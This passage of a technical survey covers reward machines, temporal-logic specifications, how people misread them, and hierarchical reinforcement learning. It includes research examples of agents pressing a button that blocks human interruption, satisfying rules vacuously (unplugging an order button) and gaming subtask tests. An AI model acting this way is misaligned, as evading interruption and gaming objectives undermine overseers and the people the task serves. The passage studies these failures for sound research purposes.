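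| 2% | 46% | 0.55 | 0.00 | 0.79 |
| 5% | 75% | 0.16 | 0.00 | 0.52 |

In a second task, where the agent had to avoid triangles, success at a 2% flip rate was 0.85 with the improved belief, 0.75 with the basic belief and 0.70 with simple tracking. The basic belief therefore doesn't do badly on every task, but its collapse in the first task shows that keeping probabilities can be worse than ignoring uncertainty.

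The improved belief requires an estimate of the detector's error rates. Using half the true rate did no harm. Using double the true rate lowered success by only 0.02 when the true rate was 2%, but reduced it to zero when the true rate was 5%. To estimate the rates, somebody has to compare the detector's output with correct labels for some episodes. The estimates may no longer apply if a trained agent spends its time in different states from those in the sample.

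Random flips also make the test easier, because they are independent from step to step, as the update assumes. The errors in the mine and the kitchen, by contrast, repeated for as long as the robot stayed in place.

### Models that write the machine

Language models can now write much of a reward machine, including its propositions and detectors. In *ARM-FM*, a model writes the automaton, Python code for the labelling function, and a short instruction for each stage. A second model criticises the draft, and a person can also check it. Using a machine made this way, an agent in a Minecraft-like world learned to gather wood, stone and iron and then mine a diamond, while an ordinary agent made almost no progress. The game's own reward for the diamond provided an independent check that the generated machine led to the right result.

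The evidence about correctness across many tasks is weaker. The researchers had several open models write automata and event detectors for 1,000 small tasks, and another language model judged the results. Larger models did better, and one wrote automata more reliably than detectors. The judging model can miss the same mistakes as the model that wrote the code, so running the code on events with known labels would be a stronger test.

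Python detectors can read the exact state of a simulated world, but a physical robot usually has only its sensors. RM-VLM therefore uses one model to write the propositions and the automaton, and a vision-language model to judge from images which propositions are true. When a robot arm had to put a cube in a drawer, its success rate was 0.87 with the reward machine, compared with 0.02 when the reward was based on the vision-language model's judgment of the whole task.

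Parac and colleagues compared the generated machines with expert-written ones for 12 tasks. The two were equivalent in 114 of 120 runs, meaning they accepted the same minimal sequences of events, up to 15 steps long. The other six generated machines were malformed, for instance because two transitions could apply at once. However, the agents in the experiments trained with the experts' propositions and machines, so their success rates don't measure how well the generated machines work.

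The vision model's labels were nearly perfect in the grid world but much less reliable for the robot arm. Its label for whether the window was fully open was correct in only 59% of frames, whereas always using "no" would have been correct in 64%. In the task of closing a drawer and a window and locking both, success was 0.53 with the model's labels and 0.97 with true ones. A different learning algorithm reached 0.92 with the model's labels, though it did worse on the two tasks with the cube. The effect of labeling errors on success therefore depends partly on the learning algorithm.

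For the cube, the vision model was right in 99.3% of frames. Its instructions included a rule that a cube that wasn't visible must be in the drawer. The rule evidently worked for the recorded episodes, but the model would also label the cube as in the drawer if a robot knocked it out of the camera's view. The robot-arm policies learned from a fixed set of recordings, so they had little chance to discover this trick, but an agent that learned by trial and error might find it.

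The instructions for choosing propositions have a similar weakness. They tell the model to "only include propositions that are necessary for representing the tasks". This keeps the vocabulary small, and only one of the 173 generated propositions went unused. But if a request for coffee doesn't mention the decorations, a model that follows these instructions won't create a proposition for them.

An expert working from the same request may leave out the same condition, and the two machines will then match. The experts' vocabulary for the robot arm has "window is fully open" but no proposition for a closed window. The machine for closing the window therefore has to treat "not fully open" as closed, although a half-open window also fits that wording. All ten generated machines for this task matched the expert's. A machine that required a fully closed window would have been closer to the request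 but would probably have counted as a mismatch.

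## Temporal-logic formulas and the ways they can be satisfied

A designer can write the task as a formula and let a program build the automaton, instead of drawing it by hand. The usual language for this is linear temporal logic (LTL), which engineers first used to verify computer systems. An LTL formula joins propositions such as "coffee picked up" with "and" ($\land$), "or" ($\lor$), "not" ($\neg$) and "implies" ($\to$), and adds operators for time.

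| Operator | Meaning | Example for a robot |
|---|---|---|
| $\mathsf{G}\,x$ (always) | $x$ is true now and at every later step | $\mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{broken}$: it never breaks a decoration |
| $\mathsf{F}\,x$ (eventually) | $x$ is true now or at some later step | $\mathsf{F}\,\text{office}$: it gets to the office sooner or later |
| $\mathsf{X}\,x$ (next) | $x$ is true at the next step | $\mathsf{X}\,\text{moving}$: it is moving one step from now |
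| $x\,\mathsf{U}\,y$ (until) | $y$ becomes true at some point, and $x$ is true at every step before that | $\neg\text{office}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{coffee}$: it gets coffee, and stays out of the office until then |

The coffee task becomes

$$\mathsf{F}(\text{coffee} \land \mathsf{F}\,\text{office}) \;\land\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{broken}.$$

A run either satisfies this formula or doesn't, and the agent's objective is to maximize the probability of satisfying it. The designer has no penalty to tune, and "always" also protects the decorations on the robot's way back, unlike a machine that stops at delivery. But if the designer forgets the second half of the formula, the robot takes the destructive route again, and even a formula that includes every condition can go wrong.

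### Writing the wrong formula

Two researchers attended a talk on using linear temporal logic (LTL) to plan robot movements. The speaker's short introduction to LTL contained a mistake that neither the speaker nor the audience noticed. This led Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) to study how well people understand LTL.

In their first round, 90 students on a logic course wrote and answered translation questions. The researchers kept the questions that exposed the most misunderstandings and gave them to three more groups: 57 students a year later, 29 researchers who already knew some LTL, and 11 students who explained their reasoning aloud.

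| Task | 57 students | 29 researchers | 11 students, thinking aloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formula into English | 23% wrong | 15% wrong | 24% wrong |
| English into formula | 47% wrong | 28% wrong | 47% wrong |

Turning English into a formula, which a designer has to do, was the hardest task. People did better when they only had to judge whether a given run satisfied a given formula.

The most common mistake in writing formulas was to leave out "always". Suppose a designer wants the robot to deliver every coffee it picks up, and writes

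$$\text{coffee} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{office}.$$

Without $\mathsf{G}$ in front, the formula applies only to the first step. The robot has no coffee then, so the formula is true whatever the robot does afterwards, and every policy is optimal.

Some people who wanted an event to happen exactly once wrote a formula of the form $\mathsf{F}(x \land \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg x)$. If $x$ is "coffee delivered", a robot that delivers ten coffees and then stops satisfies this formula, because no delivery follows the tenth. A correct version is $\mathsf{F}\,x \land \mathsf{G}(x \to \mathsf{X}\,\mathsf{G}\,\neg x)$, which requires a delivery and forbids any more after it.

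Students also assumed that things stay as they are unless the formula specifies a change. This is the frame problem again. A designer who writes $\mathsf{F}\,\text{closed}$ may picture a door that closes and stays closed, but a door that closes once and then reopens also satisfies the formula.

Half of the 57 students and nine of the 11 wrongly thought that "until" ($x\,\mathsf{U}\,y$) allows $y$ never to happen. A designer who believes this might write $\neg\text{office}\;\mathsf{U}\;\text{coffee}$ just to keep the robot out of the office when it has no coffee, but the formula also requires the robot to get coffee.

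These error rates are probably higher than they would be for typical formulas, because Greenman and colleagues chose questions that had already caused trouble. The students also had no software to show them what their formulas meant. The researchers' lower rates may partly reflect clearer wording, since Greenman's team revised some questions before the third round.

### Checking a formula by eye

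Mistakes in writing a formula would matter less if reviewers could catch them. In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested whether people can do so with signal temporal logic, a relative of LTL that adds time limits and numerical comparisons. A formula can state, for example, that "within 20 seconds, the distance to the flag is less than one metre".

In one experiment, 62 people saw a game of capture the flag on a grid and a formula that constrained the blue team's plans. The formula was valid if every plan that satisfied it won the game for blue. Participants could answer that it was valid, that no plan could satisfy it, or that it allowed plans that lost, which is in effect a specification gap.

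Each person judged 30 formulas and got 45% right on average, compared with the 33% expected from guessing evenly among the three answers. People judged valid formulas correctly more than half the time, but they misjudged more than half of the formulas that allowed blue to lose. They tended to err toward approval, which is more dangerous in a reviewer than erring toward rejection.

People who knew formal methods did somewhat better, but the correlation was weak (0.28). Participants were almost equally confident in their right and wrong answers. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that called such formulas interpretable to humans, and found that none had tested the claim on people other than its authors.

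Most of the participants were new to formal methods and learned the notation during the session, so 45% is not a good estimate for professional reviewers. The notation may not have been the main obstacle, though. Some participants saw the formula written out in English and others saw it as a decision tree, and neither format made a significant difference. Checking a formula means considering every plan it allows, which is hard in any format. A program can search for a losing plan much more thoroughly, but only if somebody has written down what counts as losing, which was easy in capture the flag.

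### Satisfying a clause without using it

The formula with the missing "always" was true because the robot started without coffee. An implication is true whenever its first part is false, so an agent can satisfy "if this happens, do that" by preventing the condition from ever occurring. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction, and correctly written formulas allow it too.

Bacchiani (2026), in *Satisfaction Is Not Explanation*, works through a case on FrozenLake, a standard test world in which an agent crosses a grid of ice to a goal without falling into a hole. Two of the squares have the labels "act" and "reset", and the formula is

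$$\mathsf{F}\,\text{goal} \;\land\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{hole} \;\land\; \mathsf{G}(\text{act} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{reset}).$$

One path crosses the "act" square and later the "reset" square, while another avoids the "act" square. Both reach the goal in eight moves, earn the same reward and satisfy the formula.

To tell them apart, Bacchiani asks whether each path would still satisfy the formula if resetting were impossible. Replacing "reset" with "false" changes the last clause in two steps:

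$$\mathsf{G}(\text{act} \to \mathsf{F}\,\text{false}) \;=\; \mathsf{G}(\text{act} \to \text{false}) \;=\; \mathsf{G}\,\neg\text{act}.$$

Only the path that avoids "act" satisfies this stricter formula, so the other path was the one that needed a reset to succeed.

A policy may take different paths on different runs, so the vacuity score is a proportion:

$$V(\pi) = 1 - \Pr(\text{the run violates the stricter formula} \mid \text{it satisfies the original}).$$

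If 80 runs out of 100 satisfy the original formula and 20 of those 80 violate the stricter one, the score is $1 - 20/80 = 0.75$. The score is undefined for a policy that never satisfies the original formula.

If the designer only wanted every activation to be followed by a reset, a policy that never activates anything is fine, and its high score isn't a fault. But suppose the rule is "whenever someone orders coffee, the robot eventually delivers it". A robot that unplugs the order button satisfies this rule. The formula has a specification gap because it gives serving orders and preventing them the same probability of 1, while the designer would much rather have them served. The designer can forbid unplugging the button, but the robot could also hide from customers or lock the kitchen door, and each of these needs its own condition.

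Vacuous satisfaction also matters when a policy behaves well. If an agent always avoided the "act" square in training, there is no evidence of what it would do if something pushed it there. Bacchiani recommends tests that force the triggering event to happen.

### What the audit found

Bacchiani trained agents on FrozenLake 50 times with each of three rewards: the game's own reward, a reward for satisfying the formula, and the formula reward with potential-based shaping added. He compared each agent's vacuity score with the scores of equally successful agents. With the plain formula reward, scores were on average 0.24 higher than those of equally successful agents. With shaping they were 0.17 lower, and with the game's own reward there was no clear difference. Potential-based shaping can't change which policies are optimal, but here it affected which of several equally good policies the agents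 learned.

In other worlds, the training method made no difference. In one, a taxi had to revisit a maintenance point if it ever triggered a warning, and every agent avoided the warning. In an office like the one described earlier, going around the decorations took no extra steps, so agents avoided breaking them whatever reward they trained on. Someone who saw only that these agents satisfied the formula might credit the training, even though the map made the formula easy to satisfy.

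In one world from *AI Safety Gridworlds*, the agent can press a button that stops people from interrupting it. The game's own reward favours pressing the button, and 47 of 50 agents trained on that reward did so. The formula required the agent to reach the goal and never press the button. With either formula reward, none of the 50 agents pressed it, and they satisfied the formula half of the time, the most that this partly random world allowed.

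Some agents failed to satisfy a satisfiable formula. In a task of visiting colours in order, none of 28 agents learned the task from the plain formula reward, even after up to two million episodes, while all 28 learned it with shaping. All these worlds are small enough to calculate vacuity exactly, but in larger ones an auditor would have to estimate it from sampled runs.

### Why removing a clause can mislead

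Weakening a clause, retraining the agent and comparing the two policies can mislead an engineer about whether the clause influenced training. Bacchiani proves that if every run that satisfies the original formula also satisfies the weaker one, and some policy satisfies the original with probability 1, then that policy is optimal for both formulas. This holds whether the reward is given only for satisfaction or also includes the potential-based shaping he used.

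On FrozenLake, weakening the reset clause leaves only "reach the goal and avoid the holes". The two eight-move paths are optimal before and after the change. If the first agent avoids "act" and the retrained one crosses it and resets, the difference may come down to how the learning algorithm happened to break a tie. (An agent that activated and never reset would be more informative, because the original formula rules that out.)

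A valid comparison needs objectives that don't share an optimal policy. Bacchiani trained 50 agents to visit the "act" square on the way to the goal and 50 to avoid it. Every agent learned to meet its objective, and the two groups visited clearly different squares. So formulas can measurably influence training.

To see how often the problem might arise, the study examined 173 published specifications, made up of 149 formulas from the DeepLTL project and 24 reward-machine tasks. They contained 4,526 places where an engineer could weaken something. In 3,482 of these, retraining couldn't show which part had mattered, because the result of weakening one part couldn't be told apart from the result of weakening another. The basic checks on the form of the formula were passed by 631 places, or 14%, and none in the DeepLTL files passed every check.

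These figures describe how hard it is to test a clause's influence. Bacchiani trained no agents on the 173 specifications, so they don't show how often agents satisfy published formulas vacuously.

### Turning a formula into a reward

Most learning algorithms need a numerical reward, so somebody has to translate the formula into one. A bad translation can create a specification gap even when the formula matches the intended objective exactly.

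The problem is easiest to see with tasks that never end, such as "keep completing patrol rounds forever", or $\mathsf{G}\,\mathsf{F}\,\text{round}$. In an automaton for this formula, completing a round is an accepting transition, and a run satisfies the formula if it makes infinitely many accepting transitions. An obvious way to turn the formula into a reward function is to give a reward of 1 for each accepting transition.

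*Omega-Regular Objectives in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Hahn, Perez and colleagues, 2018) compares two policies. One is certain to make an accepting transition every ten steps. With probability 0.5, the other makes one at every step, and otherwise it fails the task. The first satisfies the formula with probability 1 and the second with probability 0.5, but their average rewards per step are 0.1 and 0.5. The reward therefore favors the policy that is less likely to satisfy the formula, as it did with the patrolling robot that risked fixing the wire.

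A formula that allows alternatives can go wrong in a different way. Suppose a robot starts in one corner of a two-by-two grid, with a pit in the opposite corner and a room in each of the other two. The robot must eventually stay in one of the rooms for good and never enter the pit. At each step it can stay put or move, and moving takes it to one of the two neighbouring squares at random. The best policy is to move once and then stay in whichever room it reaches, which always satisfies the formula.

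A translation published in 2014 would give this task two separate rewards, one for each room. Under the reward for room A, a robot that lands in room B doesn't count as successful, so it moves again. Half the time this takes it into the pit, and half the time back to the start. Its probability of success, $x$, therefore satisfies

$$x = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \cdot \tfrac12\, x, \qquad\text{so}\qquad x = \tfrac23.$$

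The reward for room B gives the same result. With either reward, the robot fails a third of the time at a task it could complete every time.

### A repair with a hidden setting

Hahn and colleagues fix both faults. They use a different type of automaton, which removes the need to choose between alternatives in advance, and they replace the running total with a probability of winning, which the agent maximises. After each accepting transition, the run ends in a winning state with probability $1-\zeta$. An agent that patrols forever therefore wins eventually, however slow its rounds are, while one that stops after $k$ rounds wins with probability $1 - \zeta^k$.

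They prove that the best policy in the lottery also maximises the probability of satisfying the formula, provided that $\zeta$ is close enough to 1. How close depends on the environment. Suppose a robot can patrol where it is until its battery dies after 20 rounds, or cross a bridge to a charger, where it can patrol forever. The bridge has a 50% chance of collapsing. Only crossing can satisfy the formula, and it wins the lottery with probability 0.5. With $\zeta = 0.9$, staying wins with probability $1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 0.88$, so the robot stays. With $\zeta = 0.99$, staying wins with probability 0.18, so the robot crosses.

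The setting $\zeta$ has to exceed about 0.966 here, and about 0.9965 if the battery lasts 200 rounds. A designer who doesn't know the environment can't calculate this threshold, and Alur and colleagues note that in practice people choose a large default. But a very large value makes feedback rare. With $\zeta = 0.9999$, an agent has to complete 10,000 rounds on average to win once.

Even "eventually reach the office" is awkward to translate into a discounted reward. Suppose arrival earns a reward of 1 and the discount factor is $\gamma = 0.99$. A route that always gets there in 100 steps has an expected return of $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$, while a shortcut that gets there in 5 steps half of the time, and otherwise never, has an expected return of $0.5 \times 0.99^{5} \approx 0.48$. The shortcut therefore has the higher return, even though the sure route is more likely to satisfy the formula.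 Raising $\gamma$ to 0.999 corrects the order, but a sure route of 1,000 steps would reverse it again.

This is one case of a general mismatch that Alur and colleagues proved, and the mismatch remains even if the reward can depend on the entire history. Average reward works for this formula because, if the robot earns 1 at every step after it arrives, its expected long-run average reward equals its probability of arriving. But Alur and colleagues also proved that no single reward machine with average reward works for "infinitely often" in every environment.

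Earlier work left open whether a translation could succeed if it built a different machine for each set of states and actions. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* (2025) cites a later paper on translating LTL into average rewards while preserving optimal policies.

### Limits on learning from formulas

An agent may fail to learn the best policy for a formula, however well somebody translates the formula. *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2021) explains this with two almost identical environments. In a robot version, a door to the office has two buttons. One opens the door and the other locks it permanently, but each press works only with probability $p$ and otherwise does nothing. The task is $\mathsf{F}\,\text{office}$.

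A robot that keeps pressing the right button gets in eventually, with probability 1, and one that keeps pressing the wrong button never does. Until a press works, the robot can't tell which is which, even if it can restart and try again as often as it likes. To choose correctly with probability at least $1-\delta$, it needs at least

$$N \ge \frac{\log(2\delta)}{\log(1-p)}$$

trials. For $\delta = 0.1$ this is about 1,600 trials when $p$ is one in a thousand, and 1.6 million when $p$ is one in a million. Since the robot doesn't know $p$, no fixed number of trials is enough.

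Yang and colleagues prove that the same difficulty affects every LTL formula except those whose truth can be determined within a fixed number of steps, such as "the light stays on for two steps". For all other formulas, no algorithm can guarantee a nearly optimal policy in every environment after a number of trials fixed in advance. Alur and colleagues independently proved a similar result for "always" formulas. When Yang and colleagues ran existing algorithms on the two-environment problem with $p$ between 0.1 and 0.001, the number of samples needed rose steeply as $p$ fell.

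Discounted rewards avoid this limit because rewards far in the future add almost nothing to the return. If $p$ is one in a million and $\gamma = 0.99$, even the right button is worth only about 0.0001, so choosing the wrong one barely lowers the return, while under the formula the same mistake loses all the achievable value.

When a robot guesses wrong at the door, the failure is weak optimisation, in the sense used earlier, rather than a specification gap, because the formula's ranking of the buttons still matches the designer's. An engineer who sees a locked door may misdiagnose the failure and be tempted to rewrite a correct formula.

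The theorem rules out a guarantee for all environments, but designers can accept a weaker guarantee or supply more information. For example, guarantees are possible if the designer knows the smallest transition probability in the environment. Some algorithms instead report a guaranteed minimum for their policy's performance, though that minimum may be zero. *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* also cites a more recent paper on regret-free learning from LTL, where regret is the amount an agent loses by not acting optimally from the start. Because the theorem applies to every algorithm, any such method also has to rely on extra assumptions or a weaker guarantee.

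The simplest workaround is to add a deadline. After 100 steps, it is clear whether a run has satisfied "Reach the office within 100 steps", and most training episodes have a time limit anyway. But a deadline changes the task. A sure route of 120 steps now always fails, so a shortcut that works half the time becomes the better choice. A designer who adds a deadline to make learning possible has to check that the task itself calls for one.

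### Degrees of satisfaction

*Expressive Temporal Specifications for Reward Monitoring* (Adalat and Belardinelli, 2025) rewards partial progress by giving each proposition a value between 0 and 1 and calculating how fully the run so far satisfies the formula. "And" takes the smaller of two values, "always" takes the lowest value so far, and "eventually" takes the highest. The agent receives the result as a reward at every step. In the paper's experiments, these rewards did at least as well as true-or-false rewards on task completion and learning speed, and better in some environments.

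With graded rewards, the designer must decide, for example, how close to the desk counts as 0.6 of the way to "at the desk". Adding up the rewards over an episode can also rank behaviors differently from the formula. Suppose an episode lasts 20 steps and the task is to reach the desk eventually. A robot that gets to a nearby dead end at step 2 and stays there, scoring 0.6 per step, earns $19 \times 0.6 = 11.4$. A robot that takes another route, scores 0 on the way and reaches the desk at step 11 earns 10 by staying there. Under the formula, the second robot's final value is 1 and the first robot's is 0.6.

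Signal temporal logic has a similar measure, robustness, which records the margin by which a run satisfies or violates a formula. Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai (2026), in *Reward Machines for Signal Temporal Logic*, decided against maximising its average because an agent could make up for frequent violations with a few large margins. For example, a car that exceeds the required distance from a pedestrian by ten metres half of the time and falls short by one metre the other half has an average margin of 4.5 metres, while a car that always exceeds the distance by one metre has an average margin of one metre.

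Bozkurt and colleagues translate a temporal-logic formula into a reward machine with clocks and aim to maximize the probability of satisfying the formula. In their simulations, agents trained this way learned faster than agents trained with robustness rewards and satisfied long formulas more often. They state that any policy with the maximum return of 1 satisfies the formula with probability 1. This guarantee doesn't cover policies with lower returns.

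## Tasks split into subtasks

Hierarchical reinforcement learning divides a task into subtasks. For example, delivering coffee becomes "get coffee" and "go to the office". The agent has a separate policy for each subtask, and a top-level policy chooses which one to run next. The subtask boundaries, stopping conditions and local rewards are part of the specification when a person writes them, and any of them can have a gap.

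### Three ways to write the structure

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999), in *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs*, extended actions to include options, which are policies that an agent follows for a period. An option consists of a set of states where it can start, a policy, and a probability of stopping in each state. An earlier report on options, also titled *Between MDPs and Semi-MDPs*, gives going to lunch and travelling to a distant city as examples. The designer can supply options in advance or let the agent learn them. In the simplest version, the designer writes each option's complete policy and the agent learns only when to run each one.

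Parr and Russell (1997), in *Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchies of Machines*, let the designer write a program and leave some decisions open. Their programs are automata that can take an action, call another automaton, stop, or reach a choice point, where the agent learns which listed alternative is best. They wrote one for a robot in a maze with about 3,600 states. At each intersection the robot chooses a direction, and at each obstacle it chooses between following the wall and backing away. Wall-following fails on some concave obstacles, and backing away always works but can waste time, so they left the robot to learn which to use.

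In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (Dietterich, 2000), the designer describes what each subtask should achieve and the agent learns the policies. In the main example, a taxi on a five-by-five grid has to pick up a passenger and drop them at their destination. The subtasks "get" and "put" both call the subtask "navigate". For each subtask, the designer writes a test for when it ends, a list of the actions and subtasks it may use, and a local reward for each way it can end. The ordinary rewards, such as −1 for each action, also count while a subtask is running.

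| Form | What the designer writes | What the agent learns |
|---|---|---|
| Options (simplest version) | Where each option can start, its policy, and when it stops | Which option to run next |
| Partial programs | Programs with choice points | What to do at each choice point |
| MAXQ | When each subtask ends, what it may use, and its local reward | A policy for every subtask |

Fixed options and partial programs don't change the reward, but they rule out some behaviour. Parr and Russell's simplest example is a program that repeatedly chooses between right and down. If the agent can reach the goal only by going up, it never gets there, however large the reward. MAXQ also rules out some behaviour, and its local rewards give each subtask its own ranking of behaviour, which may conflict with the ranking for the whole task.

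### Two kinds of optimality

A policy is hierarchically optimal if it has the highest expected return on the whole task among the policies that fit a given hierarchy. It is recursively optimal if each subtask's policy has the highest expected local return, given the policies of the subtasks it calls. Some learning algorithms for fixed options and partial programs converge to a hierarchically optimal policy. Dietterich's algorithm for MAXQ guarantees only a recursively optimal one.

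A small example shows that the two can differ. An office has two coffee machines, the reward for delivering coffee is 1, and $\gamma = 0.9$, with one factor of $\gamma$ per step as before. The hierarchy is "get coffee, then go to the office", and "get coffee" gives a local reward of 1 for picking up a cup at either machine.

| Machine | Steps to the machine | Steps from there to the office | Local return | Return on the whole task |
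|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near | 3 | 10 | $0.9^{3} \approx 0.729$ | $0.9^{13} \approx 0.254$ |
| Far | 5 | 4 | $0.9^{5} \approx 0.590$ | $0.9^{9} \approx 0.387$ |

Both plans fit the hierarchy, so the hierarchically optimal policy uses the far machine. The recursively optimal policy uses the near one, because the local reward for "get coffee" is higher that way and doesn't account for what happens next. The reward for the whole task is correct, but further training won't help, because the robot already does both subtasks as well as their local rewards allow.

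The problem would disappear if there were only one coffee machine. Dietterich says nobody had noticed it before because earlier work used subtasks with a single final state.

### Correcting the local reward

The designer can give the better ending a larger reward. If "get coffee" gives a reward of 1 at the far machine and $b$ at the near one, the robot chooses the far machine when $0.729\,b < 0.590$, or $b < 0.81$.

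A value that works from one starting square can fail from another. Suppose the designer picks $b = 0.4$, and the robot starts one step from the near machine and nine from the far one. The near machine is better for the whole task (11 steps against 13), but the local returns are 0.36 for the near machine and 0.387 for the far one, so the robot walks to the far one. The designer can get the right choice from every square by setting each machine's reward to the value of standing there with a full cup, which is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$ for the near machine and $0.9^{4} \approx 0.656$ for the far one.

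Dietterich illustrates the same repair with a room that has two doors, one 2 steps from the goal and the other 6. Local rewards of −2 and −6 lead the robot to the correct door from anywhere in the room, while equal rewards send it to the nearest. But to know these numbers, the designer must already have worked out the rest of the task. In 1995, Dean and Lin proposed starting with guesses for the values, solving the subtasks, recalculating the values and repeating. This converges to a hierarchically optimal policy, but Dietterich points out that it may take as long as solving the undivided problem.

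In his own experiments he gave a reward of 0 for every successful ending and a fixed penalty, such as −100, for every other ending. He reports that this worked very well on his test problems. These rewards steer the agent away from failure, but they don't distinguish one successful ending from another, and the coffee robot needs that distinction.

The designer can also write a separate subtask for each ending, such as "get coffee from the near machine" and "get coffee from the far machine". The top-level policy learns from the reward for the whole task, so it will pick the right one. This works if the designer realises in advance that the choice of machine matters. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) describes a related remedy, passing relevant features of the state to a subtask as parameters. For the coffee robot, the feature might be the office's location,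 but this would help only if the local reward also depended on it.

### Conditions that no subtask owns

Some conditions span two subtasks. Suppose the kitchen door must stay shut from when the robot picks up the coffee until it delivers it, and the robot can avoid the door by taking a longer way out. The designer adds "door shut" to the test for finishing "get coffee". The robot shuts the door, picks up the coffee and finishes the subtask. In the next subtask, "go to the office", the local reward depends only on reaching the office. The quickest route is through the door, so the robot opens it and leaves it open.

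Adding the condition to the reward for the whole task may not help. The top-level policy can only choose which subtask to run, and if the only policy for "go to the office" leaves the door open, every available choice violates the condition. A single temporal logic clause could cover the whole period, but in a hierarchy somebody has to copy the condition into each subtask it affects or make any violation end the task.

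Dietterich describes a similar difficulty with a taxi that can run out of fuel, which brings a penalty of 20 and ends the episode. He would like the "navigate" subtask to ignore the fuel level, so that the same policy works for every trip. But the taxi runs out of fuel while it is navigating, and the subtask can't consistently predict the penalty without the fuel level. He has the programmer divide the reward by hand. "Navigate" receives the penalty for each move, and the top level receives the fuel penalty, because the agent decides there whether to refuel. He expects dividing the reward to be easy in most domains.

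This is easy in the taxi task because every move uses one unit of fuel, so the shortest route also uses the least fuel. If hills used more fuel, the "navigate" subtask would have no incentive to go round them, and the top level couldn't make it do so.

### Endings that pass the test

A subtask can also end in a state that satisfies its test but is a bad start for the next subtask. Suppose a robot can grab a cup in one step or pick it up carefully in three, and the office is five steps away. The quick grab tilts the cup, so the coffee spills on the way half the time. For the subtask "get coffee", the quick grab returns 0.9 and the careful pickup returns 0.729. For the whole task, the quick grab returns $0.5 \times 0.9^{6} \approx 0.266$ and the careful pickup returns $0.9^{8} \approx 0.430$. A designer who knows that tilting is the problem can fix this by changing the test from "holding the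 cup" to "holding the cup upright".

The cheetah-like robot described earlier lost laps in the same way, because its subtasks ended at a marker whatever its speed.

An agent may learn to end a subtask in a way that makes no progress on the overall task. In Dietterich's two-room maze, a designer might end the second room's subtask when the robot reaches the goal or leaves the room. If both count as success, the robot usually heads for the nearest door, because it is closer than the goal. The top level then sends the robot back into the second room, and it leaves again, forever. Counting only the goal as success removes the loop.

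Dietterich found another case when he rewrote Parr and Russell's maze program for MAXQ. A subtask for leaving a hallway has to require the robot to end at a different intersection from the one where it came in. Otherwise the robot games the subtask by taking one step back, which finishes it immediately. The original program needed no such condition because the robot learned its choices from the reward for the whole task, and stepping back brings it no closer to the goal. He concludes that MAXQ requires much more care in defining when subtasks succeed, but he also warns that fixed policies can be hard to write.

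### Reward machines as subtasks

A reward machine divides a task into stages, so a program can derive the subtasks from it. Toro Icarte and colleagues create one option for each pair of connected machine states. For delivering coffee and mail in either order, this gives nine options, five that move to a new state and four that stay in the same one. Each option receives the machine's ordinary reward, plus a bonus for reaching its intended state and an adjustable penalty for reaching a different one. In the gridworld tests, the bonus was 1 and the penalty was 0.

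The top-level policy learns from the machine's reward, so it can learn to collect the coffee or the mail, whichever is closer. But each option is trained to reach its next state as soon as possible. The office gridworld has two coffee stations, and the option for getting coffee goes to the nearer one, even when using the other would make the whole trip to the office shorter. Toro Icarte and colleagues call the approach myopic and warn that it can settle on a suboptimal policy even in a small gridworld. In 60 runs on four office tasks, it learned faster at first than their method based on counterfactual experiences, but ended with worse policies.

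The loss comes from how they derive options, since the reward machine correctly gives the shorter route a higher return. They also dropped the options for staying in the same state, because no optimal top-level policy in their test worlds needed to wait. This could remove the right behaviour in a building where the robot sometimes has to wait for a corridor to clear.

*Hierarchies of Reward Machines* (Furelos-Blanco, Law and colleagues, 2022) lets one reward machine call another. In the paper's Minecraft-like world, the machine for making a book calls one machine for paper and another for leather, in either order. A hierarchy can be much shorter to write than a single flat machine. Suppose there are ten machines with three states each, where the smallest waits for two events and each of the others calls the next smaller one twice. Together they describe a sequence of $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ events,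 for which a flat machine would need 1,025 states. The paper proves that the flat version can grow exponentially with the number of levels.

Their policies are also only recursively optimal, but their method creates a separate option for each alternative in a transition's condition. If the designer has defined "coffee at the near machine" and "coffee at the far machine" as separate propositions, the condition "either one" produces two options, and the level above can choose between them. If the designer has defined a single proposition for coffee, the level above can't choose which machine to use. The choice of propositions therefore affects how well the agent performs even when both versions accept the same deliveries.

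Their hierarchies can also express conditions that don't belong to any single subtask, because entering a rejecting state in any machine makes the whole task fail. However, the upper levels learn only from subtasks that reached their goals, which makes learning more stable but presumably also hides how often a subtask fails.

With handwritten machines, agents learned the two hardest tasks faster from a hierarchy than from an equivalent flat machine, but learned a simpler task at a similar speed from either. Furelos-Blanco and colleagues consider it impractical to write such hierarchies by hand, so they also had a program learn them from sequences of events, starting with the simplest tasks. For one two-level task, the program learned a hierarchy in 1.5 seconds. The same method took 3.2 seconds to learn a flat machine, and three other methods took between 17 and 348 seconds. For harder tasks,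 the program learned a hierarchy within a few minutes, but learning a useful flat machine was infeasible. The designer still had to supply the propositions, the set of tasks and the number of levels in each task.

### Subtasks proposed by language models

Language models can now propose how to split a task into subtasks. In *ARM-FM*, a language model writes an instruction for each subtask, such as "pick up a blue key", and the agent receives a numerical encoding of the current instruction. Similar instructions have similar encodings, so what the agent learns about one key can help with another.

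GPT-4o, a 2024 model, wrote the machines for most of the tests. On three long gridworld tasks with keys, locked doors and obstacles, the agent trained with these machines earned almost the maximum reward. An ordinary learner, one with a curiosity bonus, and a language model choosing actions directly all failed on these tasks. In simulated robot manipulation, the generated subtasks also raised success rates on most tasks compared with a reward given only at the end. These results are averages over three runs.

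An agent trained on two tasks also solved a third without further training, because the model's new machine combined subtasks similar to ones from its training. In another test, a single agent learned ten tasks at once. It did worse when the researchers removed either the subtask rewards or the instructions.

The agent's total reward is the environment's own reward plus the rewards for completing stages. The paper's guarantee that this preserves the best policy for the original task applies only to well-designed machines. A designer who asks a model to divide up a new task may also lack the independent check that the test environments' own rewards provided.

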